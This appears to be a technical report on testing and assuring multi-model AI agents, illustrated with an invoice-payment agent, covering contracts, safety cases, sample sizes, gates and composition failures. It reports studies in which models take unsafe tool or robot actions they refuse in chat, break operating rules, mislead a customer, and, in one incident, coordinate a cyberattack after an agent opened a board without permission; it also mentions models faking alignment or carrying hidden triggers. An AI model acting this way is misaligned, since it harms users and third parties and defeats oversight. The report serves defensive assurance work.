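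Claude's lead is also hard to interpret. It made no tool call in 74% of neutral runs, and the last column of the table shows that all the models did badly once they used a tool. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoids tools and is not much better at telling allowed calls from forbidden ones. This may be too harsh, because making no call is often the right response to an illegitimate request. DeepSeek's odd improvement in the third column does seem to come only from avoiding tools, since its share of runs without a tool call rose from 7% to 35%. A tester can't separate caution from inactivity without knowing how often a model uses its tools for legitimate work.

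*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when they have tools. It sent five models matching requests, once in plain chat and once with tools, including one for wire transfers. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but it used tools for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those runs was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of legitimate requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. The models were fairly small or old, and the wording of the paired requests differed slightly because the versions with tools named the tool to use.

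Newer models have the same problem in at least one setting. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, dangerous tasks such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 19% when they controlled a simulated robot using camera images. Failure to recognise the objects cannot explain the whole difference, because the models still refused only 18% when told what the objects were. The study used only five tasks, each with one wording.

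*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refuse less often once they have tools available, and less often still when their instructions tell them to use those tools. A provider's refusal score from chat is therefore weak evidence of how often any component model that makes tool calls will refuse.

### Knowing a risk, spotting it and avoiding it

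An integrator might hope that a model which understands fraud will avoid taking part in it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this step by step. They collected 328 records of simulated agents doing something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered, and made three tests from each record:

- **Knowledge:** the model reads a short general description of the situation and says whether the action is risky.
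- **Identification:** the model reads the full record, with every tool call and result, and says whether it is risky.
- **Execution:** the model takes over as the agent just before the risky step, and a judge model rates what it does next.

The table gives the pass rates for four of the models, followed by two attempts to improve execution. One was a prompt with safety guidelines, and the other had the same model check each proposed action using a general summary of the situation.

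| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety prompt | Execution with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The gap is real, but the study's design exaggerates it. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on knowledge and identification. Execution was harder to pass because it required the judge's top safety rating. Tang and colleagues also chose situations in which agents had already behaved badly, so the execution rates do not predict how often an agent fails in ordinary work. The checker's results are more useful to an integrator because they suggest that a model reviewing a plan can catch mistakes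 it would make when planning.

These models are now old, and later ones do better on a related test. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) stopped recorded agent runs at a critical point and had 20 newer models write the next thought and action. In some versions the agent could safely do what the user asked, and in others every way of doing it would cause harm. The leading closed models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way existed and in 27% to 40% when none did. For general open-weight models, the ranges were 12% to 22% and 58% to 83%. Models that recognised the risk in their reasoning usually behaved more safely, but not always, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's findings on Mythos 5.

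An agent can finish the task safely when an invoice is genuine, but not when it is forged. A test set made up almost entirely of genuine invoices therefore mainly measures the easier situation. Shang and colleagues also found that 52% of cases that had been safe became unsafe when they removed the chance to review an action before it took effect. Some of that change probably comes from the situation rather than the model, because the same action is more dangerous when nobody can stop it. Either way, results from an agent that waits for human approval do not apply to one that pays invoices by itself.

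### Which properties carried over

Test results held up best when the scaffold gave the model the same information and asked for the same kind of answer. With ReAct, average scores for bias, misconceptions and sycophancy stayed within 2 points of the direct scores. Knowledge of facts about AI, which Gringras used as a control, did not fall significantly in any scaffold. Refusals in chat often did not carry over to tool calls, and knowing about a risk did not reliably make a model avoid it. The effect of map-reduce on sycophancy depended so much on the model that nobody could have predicted it from the direct scores.

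The average score can also stay nearly the same while the model gets different questions wrong. Under map-reduce, the average score for facts about AI changed by less than a point, yet 31% of individual answers switched between right and wrong. An integrator that had tested the bare model on particular suppliers' invoices could not assume that the agent would still handle those invoices correctly.

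The size of the allowed change also matters. A margin of 2 points is reasonable for comparing scaffolds on a bias benchmark, but it equals 200 payments in 10,000. Suppose the scaffold splits invoices of more than ten pages, and 1% of invoices are that long. If splitting caused the reader to return the wrong account for 5% of those invoices, average accuracy would fall by only 0.05 points. If those errors led to payments, the agent would send five payments in 10,000 to the wrong account, when the allowance is one in 10,000.

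### Reasons to test the bare model anyway

Testing a model on its own is cheap and quick. It needs no scaffold, and a provider or outside tester can do it once for thousands of buyers. The integrator can also compare several candidates under the same conditions before building anything, preferably with questions in the form the agent will use.

A bad result when a model is tested on its own is a useful early warning. A planner that misses a mismatch between two account numbers placed side by side in a short prompt will probably miss it among tool results too. There are exceptions, such as Llama 4's improvement under map-reduce, but an integrator who can choose another model has little reason to expect one. A good result justifies only further testing inside the agent.

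Bare-model scores also help locate faults. Gringras could measure the harm map-reduce did only by comparing its results with direct answers. If the invoice agent starts to miss forgeries while the planner alone still catches them, the integrator should check the scaffold before replacing the model.

### The smallest useful retest for the invoice agent

The integrator does not have to repeat every test inside the scaffold. For the invoice agent, a minimal retest could go as follows:

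1. Log everything that each model receives for about 20 invoices, some of them forged, and check that no information needed for a decision is missing. If the reader gets the same scans, prompt and settings as in its own test, on the same host, its results carry over without more work.
2. Run 300 different forged invoices through the agent with the payment tool disconnected, and count how often the planner proposes a payment to the forger.
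3. Repeat this with the scaffold set to send every decision to the fallback model.
4. Insert 300 wrong payments at the point where the scaffold holds payments for review. A good planner would produce too few of them to test the reviewer.
5. Run 300 genuine invoices, to make sure that the agent does not pass the other tests by blocking everything.

The first step alone would have shown that the planner never sees notes and that the reviewer may not see the supplier file. In the later steps, only the proposed payment counts, so a planner fails if it warns about a new account but proposes the payment anyway.

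If a model catches all 300 forgeries in a test, the integrator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of forgeries like these. One miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%. If no more than one invoice in 1,000 is forged, a planner that misses 1% of forgeries would add at most one wrong payment per 100,000 invoices, even without a reviewer. The forgeries have to differ from one another, because the integrator would learn little about other tricks from 300 copies of one. Measuring ordinary mistakes on genuine invoices still requires the replay of 30,000 stored invoices, because 300 cases are far too few.

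Testing an agent with its payment tool disconnected is a simulation, but a close simulation can be a good guide. Sun and colleagues tested six models both in simulation and on a real robot. When the models set the position of the robot's grippers, refusal rates were 19% in simulation and 18% on the real robot. Three of those models also controlled the robot by setting the angles of its joints, and their refusal rates were then 31% in simulation and 41% on the real robot.

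The retest is affordable. Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on some 17,500 runs. At that price, the 1,200 runs here would cost about $8, and even if scanned pages and stronger models made them 50 times as expensive, they would cost about $400. Writing 300 convincing forgeries would take more effort than running the tests.

The integrator should repeat the planner and fallback runs whenever it edits the system prompt. A light check, which IMDA says may be enough for a small prompt edit, seems inadequate for an agent that moves money. Adding three sentences to the prompt raised the share of GPT-5.2 runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%, while adding three different sentences lowered it to 16%.

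## Building the argument from model evidence to a claim about the agent

Testing the models inside the agent gives the integrator a separate result for each model, but the integrator's claim is about payments. The integrator has to explain why these results together show that a wrong payment is unlikely enough. Engineers often build such arguments from contracts. For the invoice agent, contracts can cut the number of tests to about an eighth, but this reduction depends on assumptions that someone has to check.

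### Contracts between components

A component satisfies its contract if its guarantee holds whenever all the contract's assumptions are true. If an assumption is false, the contract promises nothing. Assume-guarantee reasoning uses contracts as follows:

1. The integrator writes a contract for each component and checks that the guarantees together would make the system-level claim true.
2. For each assumption, it identifies what makes the assumption true. This can be another component's guarantee, code in the scaffold, or a fact about the setting.
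3. It collects evidence that each component satisfies its contract and that each assumption holds. If all of them do, the claim follows.

In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), who work at the Norwegian ship certifier DNV, describe how they used contracts for a self-navigating ferry. They first tried to write a single safety case for the whole ferry, but it had too many steps and dependencies, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to show each other all their details. With contracts, each company could answer for its own part. For example, the component that plans the ferry's movements guarantees that the ferry keeps a safe distance from obstacles. This guarantee assumes that the component has a valid route and receives data about all obstacles and the ferry itself, and that the positioning system moves the ferry where it should go. The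 sensing component guarantees the data, the positioning system guarantees the movement, and the company that deploys the ferry guarantees the route.

McGeorge and Glomsrud look for weak points by asking whether a component's guarantee could fail even though all its assumptions are true, and whether a guarantee could hold while the assumption that relies on it is false. The gap in the invoice agent is of the second kind. The reader guarantees an accurate copy of the account number on the page, and the planner assumes that the record contains the supplier's real account. A forged invoice makes that assumption false even though the guarantee holds.

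Contracts for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Part | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Legible printed invoices in four languages; same weights, precision and prompt as in the test | Returns a wrong supplier or account for fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices |
| Planner and fallback | The record is correct | Propose payment to the supplier and account in the record, or pass the invoice to a person |
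| Reviewer | Receives the invoice, the supplier file and the proposed payment | Approves fewer than 10% of wrong payments |
| Scaffold | No other software can call the payment tool | Sends no payment that the reviewer has not approved |

Car makers do something similar when they check a supplier's assumptions of use against their own vehicle. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend contracts for cars, drones and robots that contain foundation models. They note that a company can replace one component without verifying the whole system again if the new component satisfies the same contract. This helps when providers retire models, but the integrator also has to check the other components' contracts. A new reader may make different mistakes, so the reviewer's results, which the integrator measured on the old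 reader's mistakes, may no longer apply.

### Exact and probabilistic guarantees

Under an exact contract, the guarantee must hold every time. The scaffold's contract is exact, so a single unapproved payment would refute it, and an engineer can support it by analysing the code. Nobody can analyse a foundation model this way, so its contract has to be probabilistic. If the contract guarantees that the model misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices, one misread invoice does not refute it. But a probabilistic guarantee applies only to a particular mix of inputs, and evidence about one mix may not hold for another.

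When every step has to succeed, small failure rates add up. Suppose each call to a model fails once in 1,000 times, an agent makes 50 calls to complete a task, and any failure ruins the task. If the calls fail independently, the failure rate for the task is:

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

If failures are not independent, the task's failure rate could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the failures fall on the same tasks, to 5%, if no task has more than one. Adding up the calls' failure rates therefore always gives an upper limit. To show this way that the task's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the integrator would have to show that each call fails less than once in 500,000 times, which would take about 1.5 million tests without a failure. Few integrators could run that many tests, so an agent that makes many calls needs checks that catch errors.

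With a check, two things have to go wrong before a misread invoice leads to a wrong payment:

P(wrong payment) = P(reader errs) × P(reviewer approves, given that the reader erred)

This formula does not require the two models to fail independently. But the second factor has to apply to the errors the reader actually makes, and the reviewer may be especially likely to miss some of those errors if the two models have similar weaknesses.

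### A three-layer architecture

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that agents need at least three separately certified layers of checks, because some facts become available only after the agent has started to act. Each layer assumes what the layer before it guarantees. In their example, a carer asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care home and bring water to residents who need it. Before the robot moves, the first layer checks its plan against the carer's request and the home's rules, such as rest hours. Once sensor data arrives, the second layer checks whether conditions allow the plan, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, the third layer limits the force of its arm and stops the robot if a resident steps into the corridor.

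All three layers have to work, because each checks something different. Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%:

| What the integrator knows | Chance that all three layers succeed |
|---|---|
| Only the three separate rates | At least 77.0% |
| The three rates, and that failures are independent | 78.7% |
| How well each layer does on cases that passed the earlier layers (95%, 94% and 96%) | 85.7% |

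The last figure is higher because the early layers may remove cases that would cause trouble later. A strong layer cannot make up for a weak one. If the middle layer fell to 75%, the guaranteed minimum would fall to 62%, and improving the other two layers to 99% would raise it only to 73%.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that uses how often pairs of layers fail together, but they present it as a lower limit on safety when it is an upper limit. In their own example, the supposed minimum is 83.0%, but the exact result for the same figures is 82.6%. An integrator that relied on this formula would overstate its agent's safety.

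The case for exactly three layers is convincing for a robot, whose last check depends on how it moves. An invoice agent has no body, so the boundary between the second and third layers matters less. The general argument for layers still applies, because a check made before the supplier lookup cannot take account of the result. Bensalem and colleagues report no experiment, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a fully suitable method for estimating these probabilities from agents' runs, in which each step depends on the ones before. If the model changes, the contracts can stay the same, but the integrator must re-estimate every probability.

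They also suggest what they call robust contracts. Normally a guarantee lapses completely when an assumption is slightly wrong. Under a robust contract, it would weaken in proportion to the error. This works for quantities such as speed or time, but nobody has a good way to measure how much two plans written in ordinary language differ.

### Model evidence inside a whole-system safety case

Contracts connect the parts of an agent, but they do not show that the integrator has considered the right harms. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, offer a template for a complete safety case. They work at the University of York, and BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The template has four parts:

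- The ethics argument concerns whether benefits, risks and restrictions fall fairly on the people affected.
- The system argument covers the hazards of the whole system in its setting and the measures that control them.
- The purpose-specific model argument shows that a model meets the requirements the system places on it.
- The general-purpose model argument covers capabilities that would cause concern in any setting, such as helping someone make weapons.

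Engineers start with the hazards and work down to requirements for the model. In one of the examples, a satellite uses a neural network to detect wildfires. Missing a fire is a hazard, so the service has to identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captures, locate each to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of its start. False alarms are also a hazard because they draw firefighters away from real fires, so the service may not produce more than the 52 a month that an existing service averages. These requirements determine how accurate the network has to be and what data its developers need.

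Other parts of the system can make the model's requirements easier to meet. On a drone, for example, a monitor can block unexpectedly large changes of direction, so the safety case needs less evidence about the AI that stabilises its flight.

The template also shows which of a provider's test results are useful. The invoice agent's main hazard is a wrong payment, which leads to a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the agent and then to limits for the reader and reviewer. A provider's tests of whether its model could help build weapons belong in the general-purpose argument and support almost no claim about payments. The ethics argument might cover a small supplier that runs short of cash because the agent wrongly blocked its invoice.

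An integrator has fewer options than a developer when a model falls short. Habli and colleagues describe a system that recommended drug doses for sepsis patients. It proposed sudden large changes in dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers added a penalty for such changes to the training, and the figure fell to 8%. An integrator using a closed model would instead have to change the prompt, add a limit in the scaffold or choose another model.

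The BIG argument is a template that does not specify how to combine probabilities or how much evidence is enough. "The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases" says that real case studies are urgently needed.

### What safety cases for the most capable models leave out

AI companies and researchers have drafted safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares these drafts with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and finds several gaps.

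Most of the drafts focus on release and argue that the model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. In established industries, a safety case covers a system's whole life, from early design until it goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

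The drafts also lack a systematic process for identifying hazards, estimating how likely and severe each one is, and deciding who accepts the remaining risk. Some omit the argument itself. One draft puts test results directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the results justify it. The drafts also don't translate hazards into specific requirements for the model, which is difficult because the industry has few standards to work from.

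Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative for two hazardous events: a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they list measures during development, at release and afterwards. They do not show that a safety case written this way would predict failures better. Habli helped write both this critique and the BIG argument, so the two are not independent.

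The critique is still useful to integrators. For the invoice agent, a whole-life safety case would begin with the choice of models and end when the company retires the agent. The integrator can identify hazards, set requirements and keep monitoring without the provider's help. It can also write down why each test result supports the claim, which would have exposed the problem with forged invoices early.

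### Counting the tests for the invoice agent

If an agent sends a share *p* of its payments to the wrong accounts, the chance that it pays *n* independent test invoices to the right ones is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the integrator needs 0.9999^n to be at most 5%, which takes 29,956 end-to-end tests without a failure.

The split argument relies on separate tests of the reader and the reviewer. If the reader errs on fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices and the reviewer approves fewer than 10% of the resulting wrong payments, fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 goes to a wrong account. The reviewer's tests use planted errors, which are wrong payments the integrator made up. The table gives the number of tests needed if there are no failures.

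| | Each test at 95% confidence | Each test at 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reader errs on fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices | 2,995 invoices | 3,688 invoices |
| Reviewer approves fewer than 10% of wrong payments | 29 planted errors | 36 planted errors |
| Total for the split argument | 3,024 | 3,724 |
| Joint confidence | At least 90% | At least 95% |
| End-to-end tests for the same confidence | 23,025 | 29,956 |

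The joint confidence is lower because either test could wrongly pass a model. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing a model that does not meet that test's limit, so the chance that at least one does so is at most 10%. This holds even if the two tests are related, as Huang proves in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026). A fair comparison uses the same joint confidence for both methods, and at 95% the split argument needs about an eighth as many tests as the other method.

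These numbers are minimums because they assume no mistakes. If the reader makes one mistake, the integrator needs about 4,740 tests in total, with no further mistakes, to reach the same conclusion with 95% confidence. The models also need error rates well below their limits to have a good chance of passing. A reader that errs on 1 in 10,000 invoices has a 74% chance of getting all 2,995 right. A reviewer that approves 5% of wrong payments, half the limit, has a 23% chance of catching all 29 planted errors.

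The saving depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Planted errors resemble the reader's real ones | A reviewer that catches every planted error might miss half of the real ones, which would allow up to 5 wrong payments in 10,000 |
| Test invoices resemble those in use | The reader might err far more often on a new supplier's layout |
| Versions, prompts and filters stay the same | The results would describe models that the agent no longer uses |
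| The planner and fallback add no errors | Their wrong payments would come on top of the reader's |
| The reviewer receives the same information as in its test | It might approve errors that it caught in the test |
| Each test provides independent evidence | The real confidence would be lower than calculated |

Realistic planted errors are hard to make. Real errors would be best, but a reader that stays within its error limit makes fewer than three mistakes in 2,995 invoices. The integrator could collect more by giving the reader poor scans, but those errors might be easier to spot than those on clear pages.

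The calculation also leaves out forged invoices, because a reader that accurately copies a forged account number has made no error. The integrator has to add forgeries as a separate source of wrong payments. They cause at most 1 wrong payment in 100,000 if no more than 1 invoice in 1,000 is forged and the planner misses fewer than 1% of forgeries. To keep the total within 10 in 100,000, the integrator could lower the reader's limit to 9 in 10,000. For 95% joint confidence across the three tests, it would need 4,548 invoices for the reader, 39 planted errors for the reviewer and 408 forgeries for the planner, a total of 4,995 test cases. That is about a sixth of the number needed for end-to-end testing.

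A company with 30,000 stored invoices and known correct accounts for them should still run the end-to-end test, because that test needs no planted errors and counts any mistakes the planner adds. The split argument is more useful for a company with fewer invoices, or after a change to a single model.

### Separate guarantees for different situations

An average can hide situations in which a model does badly. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) therefore give a component a separate guarantee for each situation. They tested the method on a model that detects people in images from car cameras. The model found 65% of 24,650 people overall and the same share in clear daylight, but only 58% in rain at night and 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

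The last result is uncertain because it is based on so few cases. By default, CUBICS estimates a success rate as (successes + 1) / (tests + 2), which gives 25% for the fog, and reports the uncertainty separately. The model missed the truck in the only case of a truck in fog at night, and CUBICS estimates the success rate there at 33% rather than zero. It marks this estimate as very uncertain, so engineers know to collect more data. For an overall guarantee, CUBICS weights each situation by how often it occurs.

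The reader's 2,995 test invoices could hide a similar weakness. Suppose 30 of them are phone photographs and the reader gets all 30 right. The integrator can then be 95% confident only that the error rate for photographs is below 9.5%. If photographs later grew from 1% to 10% of all invoices, the reader's overall error rate could approach 1%, ten times its limit.

The planted errors need the same treatment. If 26 of the 29 involve misread digits and only three involve a wrong supplier, catching all three is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 63% for wrong suppliers. To show a miss rate below 10% for each of four kinds of error, with 95% joint confidence, the integrator would need 42 errors of each kind, or 168 in total. Adding them seems worthwhile, since the test already uses thousands of invoices.

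Herd and colleagues applied CUBICS to only one component and left combining several to future work. The number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no feature, so ten features produce 1,024 situations, many of which would have hardly any data. The method assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays constant, and it provides no guarantee for situations that nobody has listed, such as a new kind of fraud.

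### Replacing model evidence with a list of approved accounts

The integrator can avoid some of these tests with a guard in the scaffold. Suppose finance staff keep a list of approved accounts that the agent cannot change, and a few lines of code in the scaffold ensure that each payment goes only to the account listed for the named supplier. If that code is correct, the agent cannot pay an unapproved account, whatever the model outputs.

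Because the scaffold would not pay an account missing from the list, this claim no longer needs the 408 forgery tests. More importantly, the integrator no longer has to assume that at most 1 invoice in 1,000 is forged, which no test of a model could establish. It still needs evidence that the agent identifies the right supplier and not one with a similar name. If the reader names the wrong supplier on fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices and the reviewer approves fewer than 10% of those payments, the argument again requires 3,724 tests.

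Huang examined a similar rule using 456 recorded runs of an agent that handled customer service for a simulated phone company. The agent was not allowed to restore a phone line after it saw that the contract had ended. This situation arose in 32 runs, and the agent broke the rule in 30 of them. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes because it checked only the outcome. Huang then replayed the runs with a gate, which is code that can block a tool call, and the gate rejected all 30 attempts.

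A gate such as the list of accounts can only check what the records contain, so if a fraudster persuades an employee to add a false account, the scaffold will pay it. A gate also cannot make an action happen, so the list does not ensure that suppliers receive their money on time. Because Huang replayed old runs, the results do not show what the agent would have done after a refusal, such as looking for another way to restore the line.

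### Recording which claims the evidence supports

Once an agent has several kinds of checks, the integrator can easily lose track of what they support together. Huang proposes a ledger that lists every claim and accepts three kinds of contract. An exact contract covers every run under stated assumptions. A suite contract requires that, in a named set of tests, a rule applied a minimum number of times and the agent never broke it. A risk contract limits the probability of a violation for a named mix of cases, with a stated confidence.

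A claim is established if the evidence meets its contract. If the evidence does not meet the contract but the integrator has a method that could check the claim, the claim is addressed but not established. Otherwise it is unaddressed. Evidence about one version of an agent does not count for another, so the rule about ended contracts is established only for the agent with the gate.

In the telecom runs, the agent never broke seven of the 20 rules, so their suite contracts were established, but it broke each of the other 13 at least once. None of the risk contracts were established, partly because nobody knew how closely the recorded tasks matched a real company's. The benchmark marked 231 runs as failures, and checking the rules as well raised the number of flagged runs to 391. Two more methods, which looked for unsupported actions and early signs of failure, raised it to 407. The remaining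 49 runs may contain failures that none of the methods could detect. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

Even an established claim can be too narrow. One rule required the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data, and the agent followed it in all 181 runs where it applied. In one of those runs, the agent checked twice, saw that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold another gigabyte for $2. A rule that the planner must look up each supplier would be too narrow in the same way.

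Suppose the invoice agent uses the list of approved accounts and passes all the tests. Its ledger might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold pays only the listed account of the supplier named in the payment | Analysis of the code and of every route to the payment tool | Established, exact |
| The planner and fallback cannot change the supplier | Code blocks a payment if its supplier differs from the record, and sends ambiguous names to a person | Established, exact |
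| The reader names the wrong supplier on fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices | 3,688 invoices without an error | Established for invoices like those tested |
| The reviewer approves fewer than 10% of payments to wrong suppliers | 36 planted errors, all caught | Established for errors like those planted |
| The models and filters have not changed | Logged model names, daily replay of a small sample | Addressed, not established |
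| Next year's invoices resemble the test invoices | Monthly comparison of layouts, languages and suppliers | Addressed, not established |
| Every listed account belongs to the right supplier | None yet | Unaddressed |

If the last three rows are true, the first four support the claim, with at least 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 goes to a wrong account. The integrator can make the last row much more likely to be true by having staff phone each supplier, using a number they already have, before adding or changing an account. This would probably prevent more fraud than another thousand tests of the reader.

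### Where such arguments break

An argument can fail because of an assumption that nobody wrote down. If the integrator tests the reviewer with the supplier file but the scaffold does not give the reviewer that file in use, the results on the 36 planted errors are no longer evidence about the agent. McGeorge and Glomsrud observe that listing every assumption requires a strong understanding of how the technology works, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. Assumptions can also be circular. If a later version of the agent may add accounts to the approved list, the list is only as reliable as the models it is supposed to check.

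The number of tests may also overstate the evidence. Huang's 456 runs are four attempts at each of 114 tasks. For a rule the agent never broke, treating every run as independent gives an upper limit of 0.66% on the rate of violations. Counting only the 114 tasks gives 2.6%, which is more realistic because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. Similarly, if the reader's 2,995 invoices came from 200 suppliers and its errors depended entirely on the supplier's layout, the test would show only that the reader fails on fewer than 1.5% of layouts.

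Some guarantees are impossible to test. Testing the reader on any practical number of ordinary invoices cannot show that it has no hidden trigger, nor can a test today show that provider A will not change its filter next month. The integrator can sometimes replace such a guarantee with a safeguard it controls, such as the approved list for forged account numbers. Otherwise, it should state the guarantee as a condition of the claim so that whoever approves the agent can decide whether to accept the risk.

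Using the same evidence twice can make an argument look stronger than it is. In Huang's study, the benchmark and the early-warning monitor flagged 161 of the same runs, compared with 93 expected if they were independent. But Huang had trained the monitor on the benchmark's verdicts, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The invoice agent has the same problem if the reader and the reviewer are both tested against past payments, because one undetected fraud could distort both results.

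The most tempting way to reuse test cases is to improve a prompt on them before the final test. Suppose the integrator tries 20 prompts for the reviewer on the same 29 planted errors and keeps one that catches them all. If every prompt really missed 10% of wrong payments, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is about 62%. The integrator would then report 95% confidence in a reviewer that had probably passed by luck. To avoid this, the integrator should keep a separate set of planted errors for the final test, and make a new set if the reviewer fails and needs another prompt.

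## When acceptable models combine into an unsafe agent

An integrator can test every model properly and still build an unsafe agent. In a composition failure, every component meets its own requirements but the whole system does not. In the case of the forged $4,180 invoice, for example, none of the models breaks its contract, but the money goes to a fraudster.

A component that fails its own test is a simpler problem than acceptable components that are unsafe in combination, because the integrator can find it by testing that component alone. Much of the published evidence on agents with several models does not separate the two problems.

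### Two harmless capabilities

Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can email anyone but cannot see customer records. Neither can leak customer data alone, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a theorem about such pairs. Let u₁ be reading customer records, u₂ sending outside email, and f the forbidden result, a leak. One rule states that u₁ and u₂ together give f. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything an agent can reach from that set by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then:

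cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The first two closures do not contain f, so each agent is safe alone, but the pair is not. The failure depends on the rule requiring more than one capability. If every rule required only one, the pair could reach only results that at least one of the agents could already reach alone.

An integrator can use the theorem by listing the combinations of capabilities that lead to a forbidden result and checking each new agent against the list, though the full list may be very long. Spera claims that recognising a minimal dangerous combination is computationally hard. This seems to be a mistake, because the paper's own closure algorithm can quickly check whether a combination is unsafe and whether removing any one capability makes it safe.

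The invoice agent also has two abilities that are dangerous in combination. An agent that can only update the supplier file cannot move money, and an agent that can only pay listed accounts cannot pay a stranger. An agent that can do both could add any account that a fraudster prints on an invoice to the supplier file and then pay it.

The theorem leaves out probability and behaviour. A forbidden result counts as reachable once the capabilities are present, even if the agents would never combine them that way. Many office assistants would count as unsafe because they can both read records and send email. The theorem can therefore help an integrator decide where to put a guard, but not estimate how often harm would occur. The paper's abstract lists probabilities among its extensions, but a later section leaves them as an open problem.

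Spera grants that logicians already knew the pattern, and that security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine harmless permissions. Spera claims to contribute a precise version for AI agents. Spera works for a company that sells AI systems and has a provisional patent on the method.

The paper also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use runs from two public benchmarks contained a joint dependency, a step that needs several earlier results at once. An itinerary, for example, needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking. The figure does not measure how many runs were unsafe.

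### Agents that send messages

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives a second proof that includes behaviour. A sender sends its number to its partner and stops. A receiver runs a dangerous program if the number it receives matches its own, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, because the sender never runs the dangerous program and the receiver never gets a message. A sender and receiver are unsafe together only when their numbers match.

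So no list of approved agents can show which pairs are safe. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that allows both pairs must include all four agents. It would then also allow sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe.

The proof depends on testing the receiver without any messages. A tester who sent it every number would find the dangerous one. Real agents exchange ordinary language, so nobody can test every message, but an integrator can test the kinds that matter in its own agent.

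Franco and Gershenson see a resemblance to a hacking incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that one agent had opened without permission. The agents used the board to coordinate a cyberattack. The incident shows that bad behaviour can spread through messages, but it doesn't show that each agent would have behaved well alone. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that people can also deliberately combine models for misuse, even when each model is safe on its own.

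### The reply from contract-based design

Contracts can prevent some composition failures if they also cover what passes between the components. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, describe a payment that passes every check but goes to an attacker. A policy check approves a transfer to "merchant 9". Another program then looks up the merchant's bank account, substitutes the attacker's account and signs the result. Later checks let the payment through because the signature is valid and the operation is still a transfer, but no check confirms that the account belongs to merchant 9.

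Zheng and Yang list seven conditions that are together enough to rule this out. For the invoice agent, they would mean the following:

| Condition | Meaning for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Authenticated origin | A trusted system has signed the task and its limits, such as a maximum amount |
| Contract compatibility | Earlier steps guarantee everything that each step assumes |
| Context continuity | The supplier, amount and account stay the same between steps unless a trusted record justifies the change |
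| Non-amplification | No step gains authority by itself, and a value from an untrusted invoice needs separate approval before it can affect a payment |
| Canonical action binding | The permit covers this exact payment |
| Fresh finality | Just before paying, the software checks that the permit is still valid and unused |
| Complete mediation | No other route leads to the bank |

If all seven conditions hold, every payment has an unbroken record of authorisation, even if the planner is hostile. This is consistent with Spera. In the leak example, a separate contract for each agent would miss the danger. Under the conditions, customer data would stay marked as confidential when one agent handed it to the other, so the second could not email it without a separate grant.

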